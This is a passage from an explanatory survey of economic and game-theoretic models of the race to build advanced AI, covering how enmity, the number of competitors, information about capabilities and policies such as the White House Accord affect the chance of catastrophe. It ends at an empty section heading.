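In one illustration, $\delta_0$ is 11 percent and $\delta_1$ is 1 percent. If $p$ is 14 percent, level states deploy once enmity exceeds about 0.14, but a laggard gambles only above about 0.79. At that point the laggard accepts an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of winning, because it considers disaster only a little worse than defeat. If it had caught up, the same $p$ would have given it a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of winning. A laggard so far behind that its technology hardly ever works won't gamble however much it hates its rival.

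This corrects an impression left by the 2016 model. When capabilities are public in that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by $e$, so a closer race is always more dangerous. The weaker team cannot win in that equilibrium, so its recklessness cannot hurt anyone. Stafford and colleagues give the laggard a real chance of winning and of causing a disaster, which makes a hostile but capable laggard dangerous.

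The model also produces risk compensation. With an enmity of 0.3 and particular values for the other parameters, Stafford and colleagues find that states don't use their newest version if its risk of disaster is above about 20 percent. States that are level then use the weaker version, which settles the race in half of all attempts and causes a disaster in 5 percent, or one in ten of those that settle it. Suppose safety research lowers the newest version's risk from 21 to 19 percent. The states switch to that version, which settles the race in 95 percent of attempts, and one in five of those is a disaster. If the risk falls below about 17 percent, laggards also start to gamble.

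At an enmity of 0.6, the states are more willing to use the newest version, so they give it up only at a higher risk. A small safety improvement is therefore more likely to help between bitter enemies, who are using the most dangerous version anyway, than between mild rivals who are avoiding it. Research also helps most among careless competitors in the safety-performance tradeoff model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are large enough to matter, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

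They get similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when even the third level of knowledge carries risk. But they study only the equilibrium with the lowest risk, which real states may fail to find. Research in the model also advances at a fixed pace, so states can't speed it up by spending more. Although the model seems to support helping a desperate laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, they warn against applying this too generally. Outside powers might do better to reduce enmity, since doing so never raises the lowest achievable risk in the model.

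### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose an agreement to stop often argue that each side will build advanced AI whatever the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, for example, that any arms control around superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, quotes him and replies that the argument holds only if the players think the risk of disaster is low.

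In the essay's model, two sides each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If neither builds, both get 0. Winning the race safely is worth $W$, seeing the rival win safely is worth $L$, and losing control of the AI is worth $D$ to both, where $D$ is negative. The chance of losing control is $q$, and if both build, each is equally likely to finish first. A side that builds alone expects $(1-q)W + qD$, which is less than the 0 it would get if both paused once

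$$q > \frac{W}{W+|D|}.$$

This threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows one side's payoffs for $W = 1$ and $D = -9$.

| Chance of disaster ($q$) | Value of rival's success ($L$) | Only this side builds | Neither builds | Both build | Only the rival builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
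| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.45 | Deadlock |
| 20% | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | −9 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −9 | Stag hunt |

At a 5 percent risk, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a rival's success is bad ($L = -1$), both sides would still prefer a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a rival's success is no worse than nobody building anything ($L = 0$), both sides slightly prefer racing, and there is no dilemma. At a 20 percent risk, a side that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too, so the game is a stag hunt and a joint pause is an equilibrium. Making the rival's success worse, even as bad as a disaster, does not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a race between states, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might motivate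 the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run two of the competing laboratories, have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. With estimates that high, an agreement could hold if they also think a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but they may not think so. A reader objects in the comments that the leader of a laboratory might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to him.

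Even where a joint pause is an equilibrium, each side needs to trust the other, and how much trust it needs depends heavily on enmity. In the third row of the table, a side should pause if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is above 44 percent. In the fourth row, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. According to the essay, verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement. Both sides must also think the risk is high. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20, the first builds regardless, and the second, knowing this, does better to build too.

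A more damaging objection is that the essay gives a lone builder the same chance of disaster as two racing builders. In most race models the danger comes from racing, so a side that builds alone can be careful. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5 percent if one side builds and 20 percent if both do. With $L = -9$, building alone is worth 0.5, a joint pause 0, a race −5, and letting the rival build alone −9. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, although racing carries twice the threshold risk. With the milder $L = -1$, a race is worth −1.8 and letting the rival build alone −1.4. The game is then chicken, because if its rival builds, a side does better to let it build alone.

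Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, leave out the option of not building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop it, and each country chooses only between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. When the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable. They agree with their opponents that a higher perceived risk makes restraint easier to sustain. The two sides disagree about whether both countries could choose not to build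 the technology, and the answer cannot be determined from the payoffs.

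## The number of competitors and the sharing of losses

Most of the races above had two sides. With more competitors, each has a smaller chance of winning and bears a smaller share of the loss if a disaster hits them all. Both changes weaken a developer's reasons to be careful, so most models predict that a crowded race is more dangerous. There are exceptions, including one from the 2016 model itself.

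### More teams in the 2016 model

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams raise the risk of disaster when teams know everyone's capability. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, extra teams either raise the risk or leave it at zero. When teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. The table applies the formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| µ | Teams | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
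|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 0% | 16.7% | 33.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

With public information, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The average lead among n teams is µ/(n+1), so the leader has less room to be careful when there are more teams. At µ = 6, the average lead is 2 with two teams and 1 with five.

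With private information, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1 + e(n−1), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. Below that cutoff, its safety level is proportional to its capability. At an enmity of 0.5, the cutoff is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. The strongest team wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team is below the cutoff.

At µ = 6, each of two teams has a one in four chance of being below the cutoff of 1.5, so both are below it in one race out of 16. With five teams, the cutoff is 3 and each team has an even chance of being below it, so all five are below it in one race out of 32. When every team is below the cutoff, the best of five also tends to be closer to it than the best of two, so its average chance of causing a disaster is 1/6 rather than 1/3. Multiplying the two chances in each case gives a risk of disaster of 2.1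 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

At µ = 3 the order reverses. With five teams, the cutoff is 3, which no team can exceed, so all five are always weak and the risk is 16.7 percent. With two teams, both are weak in only a quarter of races, and the risk is 8.3 percent.

Extra teams make a team of any given capability less careful, but they also make the winner more capable on average. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent. At an enmity of 1, µ has to be above 7.3, where the risk is only 2.5 percent. So among fairly hostile teams, having more teams reduces the risk only when the race is already quite safe.

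When teams hardly mind losing, with enmity below 1/7, Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that a third team lowers the risk at every value of µ. This contradicts their claim that extra teams certainly make things worse when µ is low. With µ = 1 and e = 0.1, for example, the risk falls from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. Such weak enmity barely reduces anyone's precautions, so the main effect of the third team is a more capable winner.

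Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams. Splitting teams would help only in unusual conditions, and someone would have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

A merger in the model simply removes a team, but a real one also changes the gaps between the teams that remain. Suppose three teams with publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have an enmity of 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it absorbs the second team without gaining any capability, its lead doubles and it takes full precautions. If the two weaker teams merge instead and together reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. Both mergers leave two teams, but the chance of disaster is zero after the first and 80 percent after the second.

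### Entering a race at a loss

The number of teams is fixed in the 2016 model, but real teams decide whether to enter. Economists can study this decision with an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets a prize. Suppose each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort, and two leading teams each pay $1 per unit of effort. In equilibrium, their efforts add up to half the value of the prize in dollars. One unit of effort then gives a newcomer a chance of winning worth about $2, so a third team stays out if a unit costs it $2 or more.

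If AI research is hard and costs differ widely, few teams will enter the race. A second prize for a useful but lesser system would attract more teams. Governments can also change the prize through taxes or public procurement. A tax that takes half the prize would halve what the two leaders spend, but it would not by itself change their precautions.

Under this reasoning, a team that stays out of the race loses nothing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race in which staying out gives no protection. Each firm wants to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while investing in safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom".

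Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads each firm to devote a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, because it has more rivals to outpace. This shift alone makes AGI arrive sooner and raises the chance of doom once it arrives.

They also identify a critical market size above which a firm's expected payoff from the achievement of AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that size. In an account of the research by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

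An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner of the race gets 10 if there is no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a catastrophe costs every firm 5. Each of $n$ equal firms then expects

$$0.8 \times \frac{10}{n} - 0.2 \times 5 = \frac{8}{n} - 1.$$

With two firms in the race, each expects to gain 3. With eight, each expects to break even, and with ten, each expects to lose 0.2. But a firm that drops out while the other nine continue expects to lose 1, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe and can no longer win the prize. All ten therefore stay in, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI. They cannot simply agree to stop, because a firm that built AGI alone would expect to gain 7. The example keeps the chance of catastrophe fixed at 20 percent. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, that chance grows with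 the number of firms, which gives the firms another reason to prefer that there be no race.

A loss that a team suffers whether it races or not does not affect its decision to race. The "suicide region" in the subtitle of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) arises for the same reason. This effect may help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that a firm may want rules for the whole industry because they would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, though we cannot tell from the model whether a particular executive has this motive.

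Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources can improve safety in markets with few firms, since developers can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. Limiting computing power might therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues also found that cheaper compute can either raise or lower risk, but in their model the direction depended on how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A government that wanted to use compute as a policy tool would need to know about both the technology and the market.

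Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see some merit in a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety first. Such a project would add a competitor, but its caution could encourage private firms to slow down. A new entrant's effect on the race therefore depends on its aims as well as on the number of competitors.

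### The prize and the hazard externality

Gan's model separates two reasons why laboratories move faster than they would under a common rule. They compete for the commercial prize, and each ignores the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on its rivals.

In the main scenario, three laboratories each divide their computing power among research on capability, research on safety, and service to customers. Safety always gets 5 percent. When the laboratories race, they put 50 percent into capability research, and the dangerous period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists lasts 18 months. A rule that set the same research share for all three, chosen to maximize their combined payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

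Gan derives the racing speed by finding the point at which a laboratory would no longer want to arrive a month sooner. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent of the laboratory's expected payoff because it prefers money now to money later. It also raises the laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 35 percent. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, provided there is no catastrophe, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

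Against this gain stands the extra hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. Adding the hazard up over the whole period gives a cumulative hazard $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. Let $V$ be how much $H$ would fall if all three laboratories took a month longer. A single laboratory that arrives a month sooner adds only $V/3$, because each accounts for a third of the hazard in the model. The laboratories therefore keep speeding up until $V/3$ reaches 2.75 percent, which means that $V$ is about 8.3 percent. For $N$ laboratories the condition is

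$$V = Nr + m(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $m$ is the decisiveness of the contest, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Gan sets these at 0.25 percent, 0.075 per month and one half.

Under a rule that binds all the laboratories, this condition becomes $V = r$, because they slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change, and the industry as a whole bears the full $V$. The industry accepts a month of delay if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, while a racing laboratory requires a reduction 33 times as large.

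Removing one force at a time shows how the forces interact. In the table, the required hazard reduction is the value of $V$ at which the laboratories stop speeding up.

| Forces at work | Required hazard reduction per month of delay | Compute used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
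| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Laboratories race at full speed only when both forces are present, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large. The share of the risk attributed to each force therefore depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest then lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the gap. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the hazard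 externality becomes the larger cause.

These shares are less informative than they look. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then sets the decisiveness of the contest to produce that result. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the required 8.3 percent, so the contest has to supply the rest. If real laboratories hurry for some other reason, such as national rivalry or a belief that their own AI would be the safest, that effect would be attributed to the commercial prize in the model.

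The common rule in the table is also close to a halt. Only 0.06 percent of compute goes to research, so the laboratories mostly wait for safety knowledge to build up and their stock of chips to grow. A government might not tolerate such a delay. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

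### Fewer laboratories, open findings and one careful laboratory

Adding a laboratory strengthens both forces in Gan's main scenario, because each laboratory then bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has one more rival to take the prize from. Two laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research, finish in about 28 months, and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four laboratories put 95 percent into research, which is everything left after safety, finish in less than 15 months, and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe.

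Each new laboratory in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, which resembles an industry in which a large company breaks up. Gan also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. This assumption isolates the change in incentives, but it also means that the work of two laboratories becomes less dangerous when a third joins.

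Gan therefore tries the alternative, in which the hazard from each laboratory's work is fixed. Each laboratory then takes the same share of its own hazard into account, however many rivals it has. Its incentive to hurry is greatest with three laboratories and weaker with four or five, because more laboratories are competing for a prize of the same size. Total risk still rises with each laboratory added, from one to five, because each adds its own hazard. Gan finds this in numerical cases and does not prove it in general.

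Publishing research could slow the race without reducing the number of laboratories. If every laboratory immediately published each finding about capability, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because any laboratory's research would move all of them forward together. A contribution that brought everyone's arrival forward by a month would add the whole of $V$ to the hazard faced by the laboratory that made it. Gan shows that the laboratories would then choose the same average speed as under the common rule.

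Firms invest less in discoveries that their rivals can use for free, which economists usually regard as a fault of open research. In Gan's model, the lower investment is the benefit. But this result requires laboratories to publish everything immediately. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start during the delay, and one that does some of its work in secret has a private reason to speed up. Foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out of the model, could also read whatever the laboratories publish.

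If a single laboratory slows down, the others remain in a race. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the level the common rule would require, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Most of that drop comes from the first laboratory's own cut, since the risk would be about 61 percent even if its rivals had not slowed. The total reduction in risk is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve.

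When one laboratory slows down slightly, the others also slow a little if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. For three laboratories, this threshold is 3, which is the value Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four laboratories, the threshold rises to 8.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about commitment. According to the Harris School's account of their work, competitors slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution, which can leave every firm better off. The disagreement matters for a laboratory deciding whether to hold back alone. In Gan's scenario, its restraint reduces the danger even if its rivals don't respond, but they can win the prize while it waits.

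### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

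Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory in the model gains as much as before from arriving early. Even a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail, because a laboratory could improve its odds of winning by breaking it. Making the accord's four layers of oversight legally binding would not slow the race either, since each laboratory could still choose its own speed.

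The accord might still reduce risk by making laboratories do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories respond by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, which is the risk compensation described in the previous section. At the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent.

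Audits could instead make each hour of safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their speed. But they speed up, putting 61 percent of their compute into research instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. With larger improvements, the faster race also offsets about a quarter to a third of the gain. It never offsets all of it in these cases, so the audits would be worth having.

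The claim that the accord leaves speed unchanged depends on how the model represents the accord. Gan treats audits as a source of more or better safety work and does not model what happens when an auditor finds a problem. An auditor who could delay the training of a dangerous system would limit speed, whatever the accord's text covered. The accord commits companies to fixing the problems they find, but it has no penalties, so such a delay would depend on the company's own board.

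A shared limit on the pace of research would face legal as well as political obstacles. Competition law exists to stop rivals from jointly holding back, and an agreement to do less research looks like a case of this. Gan argues that regulators should distinguish such a limit from an agreement on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. The limit would also need monitoring, because a laboratory that secretly sped up would gain an advantage over the others.

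### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. These figures are the group's judgments about a scenario. Gan uses another of its judgments, that strict government review would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, to determine how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Other inputs, including the size of the prize, are Gan's assumptions.

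The most important of these inputs is the one about safety research. In the model, slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later system less dangerous. But slowing down also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to those systems, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

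If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, no contest can make the laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent research share, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, which is below this limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the model's probability applies to a race at full speed and the researchers were not asked to assume one. Still, a reader who thinks the danger at full speed is that low cannot use Gan's account of why laboratories race.

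The calibration also fails when the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month with a dangerous system is then so risky that hurrying through the period has its own safety benefit. The model cannot be fitted to the assumed speed in this case, but the direction of the result still holds, and the laboratories keep racing. If Gan keeps the decisiveness of the contest at its original value, a nine-month period leads them to put 95 percent of compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent.

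Gan also tests longer periods. When the period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent, much as before. The advantage of a common rule over racing is therefore less sensitive to the inputs than the split between the contest and the hazard externality is. Both results depend on the assumption that each laboratory fixes its research share at the start, so it cannot react when a rival pulls ahead or a system misbehaves.

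### The case for competition

Competition has benefits that these models leave out. Dziuda acknowledges that it often helps consumers and encourages innovation. It can also increase spending on safety if the people harmed by unsafe products are the ones who buy them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI other firms use in their businesses. Safety failures cost those firms money, so the provider can charge them more for access to a safer model. Competition among the firms generally increases investment in safety. Audits and fines increase it further without public funds, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption.

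The competition in this model is among the provider's customers, so the result is compatible with a dangerous race among providers. The result also concerns losses that the customers themselves bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, who have no contract with the developer and cannot pay it to be more careful. Customers can reward a provider for preventing failures that they notice and bear the losses from, but choosing a safer provider does not remove the small chance that another provider's system causes a catastrophe that hits everyone.

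Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit when deciding whether to deploy a risky AI system. If being first brings a large advantage, competition leads to premature deployment. But firms can also learn about the risks by watching a rival's system in use, so each may wait for another to deploy first. Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely related. An industry whose firms all build similar systems would therefore be more prone to a race than one with the same number of firms but more varied methods.

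These models may make a single developer look safer than it is. A lone team in the 2016 model has nobody to beat, so it would take full precautions, and merging all the teams would end the danger. But the model leaves out the power the merged team would hold and the prices it could charge. Gan's common rule likewise leaves out the benefits to customers. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would have to weigh those effects separately.

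## What the teams know about each other's capabilities

A leak, a demonstration or a published test score may change only what the teams know about each other's capabilities. In the 2016 model, that change alone can raise the risk of disaster from zero to more than half. In the simplest case, where no team knows any capability, including its own, the safety level was $s = \mu/(en)$. The other two cases need separate derivations.

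### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team can choose its safety level based on its own capability, so the solution is a rule, $s(x)$, that gives a safety level for every capability $x$. Suppose two teams follow the same rule and the more capable one always gets the higher score. A team with capability $x$ then wins whenever its rival's capability is below $x$, which has probability $x/\mu$.

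If the team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, it overtakes the rival if the rival was ahead in score by less than $\varepsilon$. Stronger teams take more precautions, so a rival that is stronger by $\delta$ is ahead in score by only $\delta(1-s'(x))$, where $s'(x)$ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The team therefore overtakes the rival if the rival is stronger by up to $\varepsilon/(1-s'(x))$. The chance that the rival is in this range is $\varepsilon/(\mu(1-s'(x)))$, and overtaking it is worth $se$, as in the earlier derivation.

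The cost of the cut comes from races the team would have won anyway. It wins these with probability $x/\mu$, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon x/\mu$. Setting the gain equal to the loss, we can cancel $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ to get

$$\frac{s(x)\,e}{1-s'(x)} = x.$$

A rule of the form $s(x) = kx$ solves this equation if $ke = 1-k$, so $k = 1/(1+e)$. With $n$ teams there are $n-1$ rivals to overtake, and $e(n-1)$ takes the place of $e$. The general rule is

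$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

up to the limit of 1. The range $\mu$ has dropped out, so a team of a given capability takes the same precautions however wide the range is. A wider range lowers the risk only because the winner tends to be stronger.

For two teams, the stronger one's capability is $2\mu/3$ on average, so the risk is $1 - \frac{2\mu}{3(1+e)}$ when $\mu$ is at most $1+e$. If $\mu$ is larger, teams with capability above $1+e$ take full precautions and the risk is $\frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2}$.

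The rule also shows why it is safer for teams not to know their capabilities. A team with the highest possible capability, $\mu$, chooses a safety level of $\mu/(1+e)$. Without information, both teams choose $\mu/(2e)$, which is at least as high because $e$ is at most 1. For example, when $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams without information both choose 0.5. If they know their own capabilities, only a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level that high.

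### When every team knows every capability

With public information, the leader and the runner-up both know the size of the lead, $\Delta$. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of $s$. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, so winning would be worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. Overtaking is worthwhile if

$$s - \Delta > s(1-e), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

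The leader can therefore take precautions up to $\Delta/e$ without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, since it wins anyway and a safer victory is worth more. Teams further back have a larger gap to close, so they don't try to overtake either.

Suppose the two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up chooses 0.3, which gives both a score of 0.3. We can assume the leader wins the tie or is very slightly ahead. If the runner-up raised its safety level to 0.5, the leader could raise its own to almost 0.8 and still win, but then the runner-up would do better to lower its safety level and win.

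The average lead between two teams is $\mu/3$, so the risk is $1-\frac{\mu}{3e}$ when $\mu$ is at most $e$. When $\mu$ is larger, some leads are large enough for full precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams simplifies to

$$\text{risk} = \frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}.$$

Knowing the rival's capability can make the same team more or less careful. With an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.45. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 0.6, it lowers its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 55 to 70 percent. If the rival's capability is only 0.3, the leader instead raises its safety level to 0.6, which reduces the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

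### Why the order of the two cases changes

These two examples give the risk for two teams.

| Enmity ($e$) | $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Public information is more dangerous than private information in the first row and less dangerous in the second. Suppose the leader has capability $x$. The rival's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $x$, so the leader's average lead is $x/2$. If safety levels had no upper limit, the leader would choose an average safety level of $x/(2e)$ with public information, which is at least as high as the $x/(1+e)$ it chooses with private information. Public information would then never be more dangerous.

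The upper limit of 1 changes this. A leader that is far ahead can't use its whole lead, because it can't be more than fully safe, while a leader that is barely ahead still has to take large risks. In both rows, this raises the risk with public information from 0.33 to 0.42. In the first row, the risk with private information would also be 0.33 without the limit. In the second row, the risk is still higher with private information, at 0.56, because no team is strong enough to take full precautions without knowing its rival's capability.

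The difference grows when capability matters a great deal. With $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, a disaster under private information requires both teams to have capabilities below 2, which happens in 4 percent of races. Under public information, it requires only that their capabilities be within 1 of each other, which happens in 19 percent. The resulting risks are 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, in general, the risk with private information falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$, because all $n$ teams must be weak. The risk with public information falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$, because two strong teams can still be close in capability.

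For two teams and $\mu$ of at least $1+e$, the formulas make public information more dangerous when

$$\mu > \frac{(1+e)^2+e^2}{3e}.$$

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with $(1+e)^3$ in place of $(1+e)^2$, which appears to be a mistake. At an enmity of 0.5, the correct threshold is 1.67 and the printed one is 2.42. At $\mu = 2$, which lies between the two thresholds, the risk is 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private information, as the squared version predicts.

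The threshold depends heavily on enmity. Rivals with an enmity of 0.1 are safer with public information until $\mu$ exceeds about 4.1. When enmity is above about 0.62, the threshold is below $1+e$, where this condition no longer applies. The full formulas give a threshold of about 1.44 for an enmity of 0.9. At an enmity of 1, the two risks are equal up to $\mu = 1$, and public information is more dangerous above that.

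### The information hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of knowing more about capabilities an information hazard, a term that Bostrom introduced in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. In the model, each team responds sensibly to the information, but their combined responses make all of them worse off on average. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, each of two teams expects a payoff of 0.5 if neither knows either team's capability, 0.33 if each knows only its own, and 0.29 if both know both capabilities.

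Information can have negative value in a game because rivals react to what a player knows. A person deciding alone can ignore useless information, so learning something for free should never leave them worse off in expectation. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), a paper about AI systems that advise people in conflicts, credits the idea of negative value to Schelling (1960) and gives an example in which a well-informed AI lowers the payoff of the person it is trying to help. The AI would do better to keep quiet, but a promise of silence isn't credible unless the AI can commit to it before learning the facts.

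Teams in an AI race may have the same difficulty. They would all agree before the race to remain ignorant, but a team that turned out to be far ahead might want everyone to know. In the example above, the leader's chance of a successful victory rises from 45 to 60 percent if both teams learn that the rival's capability is only 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues don't let teams choose what to reveal. Neither do Emery-Xu and colleagues, who suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later models.

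In the 2016 results, having no information is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but a team that already knows its own strength may be safer if it also learns its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity and the importance of capability are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They doubt that outsiders can do much to control what teams know, and they warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

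### Adding luck to the race

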